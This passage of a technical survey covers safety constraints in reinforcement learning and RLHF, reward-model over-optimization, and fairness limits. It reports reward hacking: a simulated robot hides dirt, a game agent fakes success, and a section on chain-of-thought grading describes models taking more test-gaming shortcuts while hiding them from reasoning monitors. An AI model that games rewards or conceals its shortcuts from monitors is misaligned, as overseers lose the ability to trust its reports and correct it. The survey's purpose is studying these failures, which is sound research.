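A developer can only estimate a model's average cost from a sample, and the true average may be above the limit even if the estimate is below it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this problem with a method called HC-RLHF. It holds back some prompts during training and uses the model's answers to them to calculate an upper bound on the average cost:

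$$U = \bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average cost of the m test answers, s is their standard deviation, and t is about 1.28 for 90 percent confidence and a large sample. If U is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the base model. The algorithm has at most about a 10 percent chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit, as long as prompts after release resemble those in the test.

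The team ran 30 trials with a small Qwen model. Every model passed its test, and none broke the limit on a large separate dataset. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, 30 successes in a row would happen only about 4 percent of the time.

The guarantee allows safe answers to offset unsafe ones. Suppose a model gives 4,000 test answers, half with a cost of −10 and half with a cost of 5. The standard deviation is 7.5, so the margin is 0.15. The upper bound on the average cost is about −2.35, so the model passes even though half its answers are unsafe. With more test data, it would be even more likely to pass.

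HC-RLHF's training is stricter than its final test because training adds a larger multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. With batches of 64 answers, for instance, the bound for the same model would be about 2.7, so training would discourage such a wide spread of costs. This may explain some of the improvement Chittepu and colleagues report over Safe RLHF, but the formal guarantee covers only the average.

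### A fixed penalty on the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the adjustable multiplier. Their method, CS-RLHF, keeps λ fixed and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \max\{0,\; \mathbb{E}[C] - d\}$$

This objective resembles RePO's, but it takes the average before rectifying. With Peng and colleagues' costs of −10 and 5 and a limit of zero, the average is −2.5, so the penalty is zero. RePO rectifies first, which turns the costs into 0 and 5, so its average is 2.5. Pandit and colleagues prove that if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε, the best policy exceeds the limit on average cost by at most ε. This removes the need to adjust λ during training, but the guarantee again covers only the average.

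CS-RLHF's own costs run from 0 to 1, so a very safe answer can offset only a limited amount of unsafe output. If the limit on the average cost were 0.5, the score that separates safe from unsafe answers in the team's plots, a model could still comply with half its answers at 0 and the other half at 1.

Pandit and colleagues rejected a limit on each answer because, they argue, it would require a worst-case constraint over all possible answers, and optimizing against the largest violation would be brittle. That worry is reasonable for training on the single worst answer, since one badly scored answer could determine a whole update. RePO avoids this problem by averaging the violations, so each answer in a batch of 128 has a weight of only 1/128. It trained successfully on two models and slightly increased the helpfulness score of both. Peng and colleagues' results therefore weaken the case for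 rectifying only the average, but they don't show that a model can be trained to be safe in every answer.

CS-RLHF penalizes individual answers at a later stage. In one version, the trained model writes ten candidate answers to a prompt, and a program picks the one with the highest value of R − λ max(0, C − d). If at least one candidate is within the limit and λ is large enough, the chosen answer exceeds the limit by at most ε. This guarantee applies to each chosen answer, but it depends on the cost model being right. More than 90 percent of the chosen answers were safe, compared with 60 percent for Safe RLHF.

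### One price for a frozen model

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) also corrects a model's output at run time, but without rectification. In its method, LARA, a frozen language model writes several candidate answers, and a program picks the one with the highest R − λC. The researchers choose λ in advance on a small set of prompts. In theory, raising λ never raises the average cost, so a binary search can find the lowest λ that meets the limit.

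For Llama 3.2-3B, the search gave a λ of 0.6. In tests, lower values broke the limit and higher values reduced helpfulness more than necessary. But using the same λ for every prompt can still let unsafe answers through. Suppose one candidate is an unsafe answer with a reward of 5 and a cost of 5, and another is a refusal with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With λ at 0.6, the unsafe answer scores 5 − 3 = 2 and the refusal scores 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. The program picks the unsafe answer, and safe answers to other prompts keep the average cost within the limit.

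The theory applies to choices among complete answers. The same λ is only a rule of thumb when a program uses it to steer the model word by word. When choosing among complete answers, LARA balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other run-time methods in the study, but not as well as Safe RLHF.

When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, changing λ barely affected the ratings of these chosen answers. The team attributes this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings were closely correlated (0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialized scoring models). Another possible explanation is that a higher λ lowered the cost model's scores without making the answers much safer.

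### Comparing whole distributions

A limit can also apply to the whole distribution of costs. Let Q(q) be the cost a fraction q of the way through a model's answers, sorted from lowest to highest cost. Only the worst tenth of answers have a cost above Q(0.9). One model *dominates* another in safety if its Q(q) is no higher at any q and lower at some q. A model that has to dominate its starting point can't make its worst answers more harmful in exchange for making ordinary ones safer.

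In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) base a training method called RAD on this idea. The method compares the new model only with the original, so it doesn't ensure that the new model is safe. If the original model's costs are −4 and 6, each for half its answers, a new model with costs of −10 and 5 in the same shares dominates it, although half the new model's answers are still unsafe.

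Strict dominance is hard to train for, so RAD uses a softer requirement:

$$\int_0^1 \max\{0,\; Q_{\text{original}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q)\}\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The threshold κ is the amount of improvement developers require. This formula adds up the improvements and ignores any positions where cost has risen, so improvements in some positions can again make up for higher costs in others. For example, suppose a new model has a cost of −14 in half of all cases and 9 in the other half. The first half is an improvement of 10, so the model scores 5, and the rise from 6 to 9 in the other half subtracts nothing. The paper acknowledges that a high score does not by itself prove dominance.

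Developers can reduce the problem by giving more weight to the worst answers. If all the weight is on the worst half, the model with costs of −14 and 9 scores zero. In tests on a standard safety dataset and on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, RAD's answers were less harmful than Safe RLHF's and about as helpful.

### Limits on the worst episodes and on every state

Putting all the weight on the worst few percent of outcomes gives *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average loss over those outcomes. Banking rules use the same quantity under the name expected shortfall. Researchers in control have combined CVaR limits with Lagrange multipliers since at least 2018.

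Such a limit changes the best behaviour for the agent with three policies. With a limit of 25 on average cost, the agent earned the most, 15, by mixing cautious episodes (reward 10, cost 0) with reckless ones (reward 20, cost 50). If instead the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes may not exceed 25, a cautious agent can be reckless in at most 5 percent of episodes, for an average reward of 10.5. The best choice is now the moderate policy, which meets the limit in every episode and earns 14. A limit of 25 on the cost of each episode has the same effect. Under either limit, the agent earns 1 less than before and has no reason to randomize.

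In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) set a limit in every state. They point out that using one penalty multiplier for all states tends to make a robot too careful in safe places and not careful enough near hazards, so they use a second neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state. Earlier networks of this kind oscillated badly because an excessive penalty in one state spread to similar states that were actually safe.

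The team's method, ALaM, makes two changes. It adds a penalty that grows with the square of the predicted violation, which takes effect before the multipliers have had time to respond. It also trains the network to match a calculated target for each state x:

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x) = \max\{0,\; \lambda(x) + \rho F(x)\}$$

Here F(x) is the robot's expected discounted number of violations from state x onwards, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The strict form of the limit is F(x) ≤ 0, which means no future violations.

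In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues relaxed the limit to 0.1 to keep the robots from becoming too cautious. With their discount factor of 0.99, this allows a steady rate of about one violation per 1,000 steps, compared with 25 under the usual Safety Gym limit.

They trained each method five times on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, for four million steps each time. ALaM had the best overall balance of reward and cost. In tasks where a robot had to press buttons, the single multiplier led to severe violations, while PID control and an older multiplier network made the robots so cautious that their performance suffered. Around an obstacle, ALaM's penalties rose as the robot moved faster and needed more room to brake. But the main comparison uses average cost per episode, so it doesn't show how often the limit held in individual states.

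### The price of stricter limits

The easiest way to make an answer safe is often to refuse or to leave out useful detail. Pandit and colleagues saw this when they varied the penalty λ in CS-RLHF. With λ between 3 and 10, many answers to *jailbreak* prompts, which people write to get past a model's safety training, remained unsafe. With λ fixed at 30, every answer was safe, but many were much less helpful.

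A milder penalty did not have this effect. The team also used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones containing alarming words. Human reviewers counted 225 cases in which CS-RLHF rightly answered and 191 in which it rightly refused, compared with 221 and 179 for Safe RLHF. CS-RLHF also used a different cost model, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

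RePO's helpfulness scores did not fall, but its test prompts came from safety datasets, so the scores provide little evidence about how often it refuses ordinary requests. On Llama, SACPO raised helpfulness by 2.90 points and RePO by only 0.16. Some of that difference may come from RePO giving up helpful but unsafe answers. With LARA, raising λ from 0.6 to 2.0 reduced helpfulness and made the answers only marginally less harmful.

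Stronger guarantees also take more data. The largest HC-RLHF experiment reserved 4,000 prompts for the safety test and covered five limits on average cost, from 0 down to −12, with one trial per limit. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

Checking individual answers takes more testing than checking an average. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is unsafe, a developer needs about 3,000 randomly chosen test answers with none unsafe. If one is unsafe, the developer needs about 4,700. For a limit of one in a million, the developer would need about three million answers with none unsafe, and someone would have to judge them all or trust a cost model to do it.

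## Experiments in which the measure misses the behaviour

A developer learns little from three million test answers if the cost model that judges them misses some kind of harm. In each experiment below, training acted on a stand-in for what the engineers cared about: a list of forbidden actions, a language model's average distance from its starting point, or the words in a model's written reasoning.

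### A robot that can hide dirt

Osei's cleaning simulation uses a grid of 25 cells. Four contain dirt and one contains a bin. The robot can move in four directions, vacuum, or put a rug over the dirt in its cell. It carries at most one unit of dirt at a time and has to deposit it in the bin. The sensor score is the number of cells that are empty or covered, so it starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true score is the number of units delivered to the bin.

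Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered all dirt always scored 24 on the sensor and delivered nothing. The policy that took dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units. The sensor score therefore did not favour cleaning.

The robot can raise the sensor score without cleaning in two ways. It can cover dirt, or it can pick dirt up and never deliver it. The cost signal charges 1 for each:

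$$\text{cost}_t = \mathbf{1}[\text{covers dirt at step } t] + \mathbf{1}[t = T \text{ and still carrying dirt}]$$

Here T is the last of the episode's 40 steps. During training, the robot's reward at each step is the change in the sensor score, plus a small bonus for moving towards dirt or the bin, minus λ times the cost. Osei kept λ at 2.0, so the penalty is fixed, with no limit d and no rule for updating λ. Covering a unit of dirt adds 1 to the reward through the sensor score and subtracts 2 through the penalty, so it is worse than leaving the dirt alone.

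The cost also has an exact relation to the true score. Every unit that disappears from the sensor's view is under a rug, in the bin or still in the robot, so over an episode

$$\text{gain in sensor score} = \text{units delivered} + \text{total cost}$$

If a hard rule kept the robot's total cost at or below 1, a robot that removed three units from view would have delivered at least two in every episode, not just on average. Osei proved this bound but trained the robot with the fixed penalty, which doesn't guarantee it.

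In its final run, the penalized robot delivered two of the four units of dirt and covered none, while the unpenalized robot covered two and delivered none. Osei writes that the penalty removed both tricks. But the penalized robot's total cost was 1 despite covering nothing, so it must have ended the run with a unit still on board. The unpenalized robot's sensor score of 23 implies that three units had disappeared from view, but the accounting lists only two.

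Discounting may explain the undelivered unit. The robot gains 1 as soon as it picks up dirt and loses 2 only at the end of the episode. With the discount factor of 0.95, a loss of 2 14 steps later counts as 2 × 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.98. So, ignoring the small bonus, picking up dirt at least 14 steps before the end is worthwhile even if the robot never delivers it. The network's input also leaves out the time, so the robot can't tell when the penalty is near.

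### Demonstrations and unknown tricks

The robot doesn't learn to clean just because the tricks no longer gain reward, because random exploration rarely completes a delivery. So before training, Osei generated 20 episodes of cleaning without the tricks, then drew half of every training batch from them.

An earlier version stored these demonstrations in the same memory as the robot's own experience. New experience eventually overwrote them, and performance on the true objective drifted back towards that of the unpenalized robot. If each demonstration lasted 40 steps, the memory would fill after about 230 of the 800 training episodes under the published settings, and the last demonstration would disappear about 20 episodes later. The drift doesn't necessarily mean that the robot went back to hiding dirt, because a robot that ignores dirt also delivers nothing. Moving the demonstrations to a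 protected store solved the problem.

Unlike the unpenalized robot, the final robot therefore had a penalty and demonstrations, and it trained for 300 more episodes. The comparison can't separate the effects of these three differences, and it covers only one layout.

Osei knew both tricks when writing the cost formula. The rules of the grid suggest that leaving undelivered dirt out of the formula would have let the robot cheat on at most one unit per episode, because it can't carry more. Leaving out covering would have let the robot hide all four units without penalty, and only the demonstrations would have favoured delivery.

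The accounting would also be wrong if the robot found a trick that nobody had thought of. Suppose it could stand on a dirty cell and block the sensor's view. The sensor score would rise by 1 with no delivery and no recorded cost, so even a hard cap on the cost would guarantee nothing about that unit.

It is hard to estimate how often designers overlook a trick that an optimizer could use. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built them. In one, a game-playing agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game, which made it appear to have succeeded. The collection includes only surprising cases, so it gives no failure rate. But the accounts represent the work of more than 100 researchers, and they suggest that it is risky to assume a list of tricks is complete in any environment much richer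 than a 25-cell grid.

### A budget for drift

Language-model developers often limit how far training may move the model from its starting point, which doesn't require a list of tricks the model might use. A reward model's scores are most reliable for answers similar to those people rated to train it, so a model that stays close to the original should have less opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

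The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the new model and the original. D is an average over the model's outputs, so a limit on D is an aggregate constraint. Training maximizes the average reward minus βD, where β is the penalty per unit of drift.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, adjusted β during training to hold the drift near a chosen target:

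$$e_k = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_k - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{k+1} = \beta_k\,(1 + 0.1\,e_k)$$

The error e_k is the relative distance from the target, and the clip keeps it between −0.2 and 0.2. If the drift is twice the target, the error is 1, the clip reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2 percent per update, which doubles it in 35 updates. When the drift is below the target, β falls, so the controller pushes the drift up towards the target.

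Ziegler and colleagues called this a proportional controller because each change in log β is roughly proportional to the error. But log β is a running total of past errors, so in the terms used for Safety Gym this is integral control, with the same tendency to react late. The clip prevents one noisy measurement from moving β very far.

The controller can hold D at its target without improving the answers, because D measures how much the probabilities have changed, whatever the reason. A model can use the allowed change to favour either more accurate answers or rare answers that the reward model badly overrates.

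### When a small drift buys a large reward

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when the second use of the budget wins. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential:

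$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{sx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0$$

If the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any reward level and any positive divergence you choose, there is provably another model whose average reward is above that level and whose divergence from the original is below that limit.

The proof constructs such a model. Pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c. Scale down everything else slightly so that the probabilities still sum to 1. The average reward rises by at least about c, because a share c/t of the answers now has a reward of at least t. The divergence is at most about

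$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(X > t)}$$

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks towards zero.

For example, let the reward consist entirely of error, with Pr(X > t) = 1/t³ for t above 1, and let c be 10. The model then has these options:

| Share of answers with an extreme error | Smallest extreme error | Rise in average reward | Divergence |
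|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 15 | 0.00003 |

By comparison, raising the share of biographies about women from 20 to 50 percent took a divergence of 0.22. In the last row, the model behaves almost exactly like the original and users would notice no improvement, but its average reward is 15 higher. A few enormous scores raise the average, much as very cautious answers offset harmful ones in safety compensation.

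This is not possible with an exponential tail. If Pr(X > t) is e^(−t), the same construction raises the average reward by 10, but the divergence stays close to 10 no matter how high the threshold is.

Kwa and colleagues could apply the theorem to language models because a model writes one word fragment at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any change in the probabilities of whole texts then corresponds to some change in how the model chooses each fragment. If true value is light-tailed, its average must return to the original model's as the divergence goes to zero. The measured reward can therefore grow without limit while the gain in true value shrinks to zero.

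The paper also proves that if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper bound, the best model's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. In that case, a stronger search for reward improves the answers even though the reward model is imperfect.

### Why a fixed budget can be worse than a fixed price

With heavy-tailed errors and a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues think the bad outcome is possible but not the most likely. Reward and drift would probably both keep growing, which would allow real improvement. They are more worried about controllers like the one Ziegler and colleagues used. If drift has to stay at a fixed level, light-tailed true value can rise only by a limited amount, and they expect it to end up near zero.

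The argument uses a model that can change the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. Making the exploits more extreme raises the reward but uses a little more of the drift budget. To stay within that budget, the model has to exploit less often or give up some quality. The more reward the exploits bring, the stronger the pressure to give up quality. Suppose exploits contribute 15 points of average reward and better quality contributes 1. Cutting the number of exploits by a tenth would lose 1.5 points, while giving up the entire improvement in quality would lose only 1.

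This part is a toy model, not a theorem, and it assumes a search strong enough to find extremely overrated answers. The zero-gap theorem for constrained reinforcement learning does not apply here because it requires bounded rewards.

Bounding the reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure, but Kwa and colleagues point out that it can also give the same reward to outcomes that differ in important ways. A stock-trading agent whose reward is clipped at a maximum and a minimum, for example, has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Clipping works better where the size of the reward matters little, as in Atari games, where researchers commonly clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

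### What the reward models' errors look like

Kwa and colleagues then measured the rewards from two open models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random word fragments, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores for the random sequences and Starling's scores for the Llama texts were roughly normal, so their tails were light. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for the random sequences also had light tails.

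Random samples rarely contain the most extreme cases, so the team also searched directly for sequences that Starling overrated. The best one they found was so improbable under the Llama model that producing it 1 percent of the time would require a divergence of more than 13. Doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Choosing ordinary high-scoring texts would raise it far more for the same divergence.

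The team therefore didn't find the failure that the theorem permits, but they can't rule it out, because their search covered very few of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. They also measured the reward, not its error. Light-tailed rewards make light-tailed errors likely, but heavy-tailed errors and heavy-tailed true values could in principle cancel, leaving a light-tailed reward.

Light tails don't rule out ordinary over-optimization, in which true quality falls as measured reward keeps rising. Leo Gao and colleagues found this in 2023 with small reward models. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the two findings are compatible because error and true value are not independent in practice.

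In one example, quality V has a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but its scores for middling answers, with V between −1 and 1, have a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the reward model looks unbiased. Suppose we keep only answers with a measured reward above 6. About one answer in a billion has a true quality above 6, while about one in a thousand is a middling answer with a large enough error to pass. Almost all the answers that pass are therefore middling, and a stricter threshold doesn't change that. A small drift budget would limit how far training can select for these answers, but it would also limit the selection of good ones.

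### Limiting the score itself

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) had more success with a different limit in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They limited the reward models' scores directly, because a higher score often indicates better quality only up to a certain level.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 to reply in everyday conversations using two scores, one for overlap with a human reply and one for whether the reply had the right intent. As these scores increased, a separate evaluation measure rose at first and then fell. The score levels at which it peaked depended on how the two scores were correlated, so a level found by optimizing one score alone could be wrong when training used both.

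Training then treated these levels as constraints. Learned multipliers weighted the two scores and kept training from pushing either one beyond its useful range. Models trained this way did better on the evaluation measure than those trained with ordinary PPO. The researchers also developed a version that searches for the right levels during a single training run.

The multipliers stopped over-optimization because the team had a second measure that stayed closer to what they wanted. They needed it to know where to set the limits, and the version of the method that searches for those limits during training has to use it repeatedly. The second measure was also automatic, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have judged the replies.

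The result is compatible with the theorem on heavy tails. A model can still meet a limit on average reward with a few enormous scores. Kwa and colleagues show that if training maximizes a bounded function of the average reward while penalizing drift, and errors are heavy-tailed, every near-optimal model ends up with almost no true improvement. Once extra reward no longer improves the training objective, the model gains most by reducing its drift. The overlap score in the conversation experiment can't exceed 1, so a few replies could not dominate its average.

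### Training pressure on written reasoning

Many current language models write a chain of thought (CoT) before answering. Developers read this text, often with another model's help, to find out whether a solution came from a shortcut, such as code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected results without solving the problem.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when the training signal acts directly on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the passage with the figures.

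Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took but did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

These percentages have different bases, so counts are easier to compare. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a set of tasks at the start, and that actual shortcuts rose by 26 percent, as suspicious features did.

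| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On these assumptions, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. Mentioned shortcuts fell by only about 10 percent, while use of the tell-tale words fell by 61 percent. The model may have used fewer of these words each time it mentioned a shortcut, or stopped discussing shortcuts it considered but didn't take. A developer who counted the words would have seen a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts than before.

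If training penalizes talk of shortcuts, a model that takes a shortcut can score higher by not mentioning it. It still gets the reward for the solution and avoids the penalty.

### How much one run can establish

This single run shows that pressure on written reasoning can coincide with less talk of shortcuts and more use of them. In a comparable Google run, the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the reward, and talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the drop in such talk.

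The experiment is weaker evidence that the pressure caused the 26 percent rise in signs of shortcuts. Reinforcement learning can make shortcuts more common without any pressure on reasoning, because shortcuts earn reward. The percentages also depend on how well Google's detectors recognize a shortcut in a solution and a mention of it in the text. If a model described its shortcuts in unfamiliar words, the detectors could miss them. There was only one run of each kind, so chance could account for part of the change, and the rates aren't a forecast for other training runs.

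OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports a milder result. An automated check showed that OpenAI had accidentally graded the models' reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company had a policy against this because a model rewarded for well-behaved reasoning may learn to omit incriminating thoughts. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well monitors could use the reasoning to detect misbehaviour, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make the reasoning less informative.

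Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. It added that Anthropic had also graded its models' reasoning by accident.

The two companies' findings don't have to conflict. In the OpenAI runs, graders could see the models' reasoning, which may have put less pressure on its wording than Google's training run did. The models may also differ in how easily they can change their written reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini models generally score higher than OpenAI's on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability. A model with more control over its reasoning could satisfy a penalty on the wording with less change to its solutions.

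## Fairness limits tested on datasets and simulated rankings

A model in training can adapt to a penalty, so engineers sometimes correct the finished model's decisions instead. Fairness researchers have tested such corrections more than anyone else. The aggregate they limit is usually a rate, such as the share of loan applications a bank approves, which must be similar across groups of people.

### One cutoff for each group

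Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, start from a score that predicts an outcome, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. They compare three limits:

- *Demographic parity*: the lender approves the same share of every group.
- *Equal opportunity*: among people who would repay, the lender approves the same share of every group.
- *Equalized odds*: the lender meets equal opportunity and also approves the same share of every group's defaulters.

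A lender can work around demographic parity by picking the best applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. Hardt and colleagues note that this can happen by accident when the lender has little data on one group. Demographic parity also rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups repay at different rates, while the other two limits always allow it.

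To meet a limit, they leave the score alone and choose a separate cutoff for each group. Suppose a lender's score gives these approval rates:

| Cutoff | Group A: repayers | Group A: defaulters | Group B: repayers | Group B: defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| 60 | 70% | 10% | 50% | 15% |
| 50 | 82% | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| 40 | 90% | 55% | 85% | 50% |

With a cutoff of 60 for everyone, the lender approves 70 percent of the repayers in group A but only 50 percent of those in group B. Lowering group B's cutoff to 50 raises its rate to 70 percent too, which satisfies equal opportunity.

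It doesn't satisfy equalized odds, because the lender now approves 30 percent of group B's defaulters and only 10 percent of group A's. No single cutoff for group A approves 70 percent of repayers and 30 percent of defaulters. But the lender can toss a coin for each applicant in group A to choose between cutoffs of 70 and 40. It then approves (50 + 90)/2 = 70 percent of the repayers and (5 + 55)/2 = 30 percent of the defaulters. Hardt and colleagues note that an equalized-odds classifier has to classify everyone as poorly as it classifies the hardest group.

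One test applied the limits to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. A single cutoff for all races earned 99.3 percent of the maximum profit, but among applicants who would have repaid, black applicants were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants. Profit fell to 92.8 percent of the maximum under equal opportunity, 80.2 percent under equalized odds and 69.8 percent under demographic parity.

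Meeting one of these limits doesn't show how a score works. Hardt and colleagues describe one score that relies partly on a stand-in for group membership, such as the languages an applicant speaks at home, and another that relies only on income, which happens to differ between the groups. They construct the cases so that score, outcome and group have the same joint distribution in both. No test that uses only those three quantities can distinguish the cases, so Hardt and colleagues recommend using their criteria to find possible problems, not to prove fairness.

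### Cutoffs against fairness built into training

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested many researchers' assumption that a simple correction after training must be worse than a method that changes the training data or the training itself. They trained 1,000 models for each of 11 scenarios from six datasets, some with a fairness method and some without. The main experiments used U.S. census records to predict income, employment, health coverage, commuting time and changes of address.

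Earlier comparisons often required group cutoffs to produce exact equality between groups, while allowing rival methods to leave a gap. Cruz and Hardt calculated the best cutoffs for any permitted gap, so they could compare methods at the same gap. Earlier comparisons also did not separate the effect of the fairness method from the quality of the underlying model. To do so, Cruz and Hardt took each fairness-trained model and chose the group cutoffs that gave the highest accuracy with no fairness limit. This step, which they call *unprocessing*, shows how good the model's scores are.

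They then took the model with the most accurate scores and adjusted only its cutoffs. It matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of error, on every dataset and at every permitted gap.

Fairness-aware training can still help by improving the predictions. On three of the five census tasks, a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores, and the cutoffs could then produce any trade-off between accuracy and equality. Extra computation may explain some of this advantage, since one of the fairness methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

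Theory also supports the result. Hardt and colleagues proved that if a score is close to the best possible prediction, the best group cutoffs produce decisions close to the best that any method could make under the limit. Standard methods probably predict nearly that well on tables of census data. But Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and other researchers have constructed cases in which cutoffs do worse.

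### Fair by race and by gender, but not by both

Group cutoffs equalize rates only between the groups on the list. Suppose a lender receives equal numbers of applications from four kinds of people and approves these shares:

| | Men | Women | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| White applicants | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| All applicants | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The approval rate is 40 percent for each race and each gender, yet black women and white men get loans a third as often as the others. A little algebra shows how much freedom the two limits leave. Write BM for the approval rate of black men, WW for that of white women, and so on. Equality by race and by gender requires

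$$BM + BW = WM + WW, \qquad BM + WM = BW + WW$$

Adding the equations gives BM = WW, and subtracting them gives BW = WM. Nothing limits the difference between BM and BW, so an optimizer can set it to whatever value is most accurate.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, use a more extreme version, with rates of 100 and 0 percent, to introduce the problem they call *fairness gerrymandering*. Designers can't solve it by protecting every possible subgroup, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of the people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore protect every subgroup that a simple rule can pick out using the protected attributes. For each such subgroup g they require

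$$\text{share}(g) \times |FP(g) - FP| \;\le\; \gamma$$

FP is the *false positive rate*, the share of truly negative cases that the classifier labels positive, and share(g) is the fraction of the whole population that belongs to g and is truly negative.

The algorithm is a game between a Learner and an Auditor. In each round, the Learner finds the classifier with the lowest sum of errors and penalties for the subgroups found so far to be treated unfairly. The Auditor then searches for the subgroup on which the average of all the Learner's classifiers breaks the limit by the most. The Auditor sets penalties as a multiplier would, but it also has to find which subgroups need them. The algorithm outputs a random mixture of the Learner's classifiers.

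The weak point is the Auditor's search, which can miss a violation. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, so their program uses a fast approximation.

The experiment used data on 1,994 U.S. communities to predict which ones had high rates of violent crime. Eighteen attributes, mostly about race, defined the subgroups. Always predicting low crime would be wrong 30 percent of the time. The error and unfairness fluctuated at first, and most runs settled after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. The resulting classifiers ranged from about 21 percent error with no unfairness that the Auditor could find to about 12 percent error with unfairness of 0.025.

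An unfairness limit of 0.025 can still allow large differences in false positive rates. If a subgroup's true negatives make up 10 percent of the population, their false positive rate can differ from the average by up to 25 percentage points. If they make up 2.5 percent or less, the limit doesn't restrict their rate.

In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), the same team tested whether ordinary training unintentionally produces gerrymandering. They audited classifiers trained to equalize false positive rates for each attribute separately, using four datasets of 396 to 2,053 records, and found that the classifiers were often substantially unfair to subgroups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites this work as a reason to audit combinations of attributes as well as single groups.

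### Limits that hold only in training

Kearns and colleagues measured fairness on the same records they used for training. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) found that a limit can hold on the training data but fail on new cases from the same source (*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*).

The remedy is to train the model on one half of the training data and adjust the multipliers using violations in the other half, so a model that has only memorized how to comply on its own half still faces a penalty. The table compares this method with ordinary constrained training. Each violation is the worst among all the limits for that dataset, and violations and errors are averages over 100 runs.

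| Dataset | Violation on new data, no limit | Violation in training, ordinary method | Violation on new data, ordinary method | Violation on new data, split data | Error on new data, ordinary method | Error on new data, split data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and crime | 0.300 | none | 0.022 | none | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Matching business listings | 0.278 | 0.026 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
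| Income | 0.075 | none | 0.011 | 0.005 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
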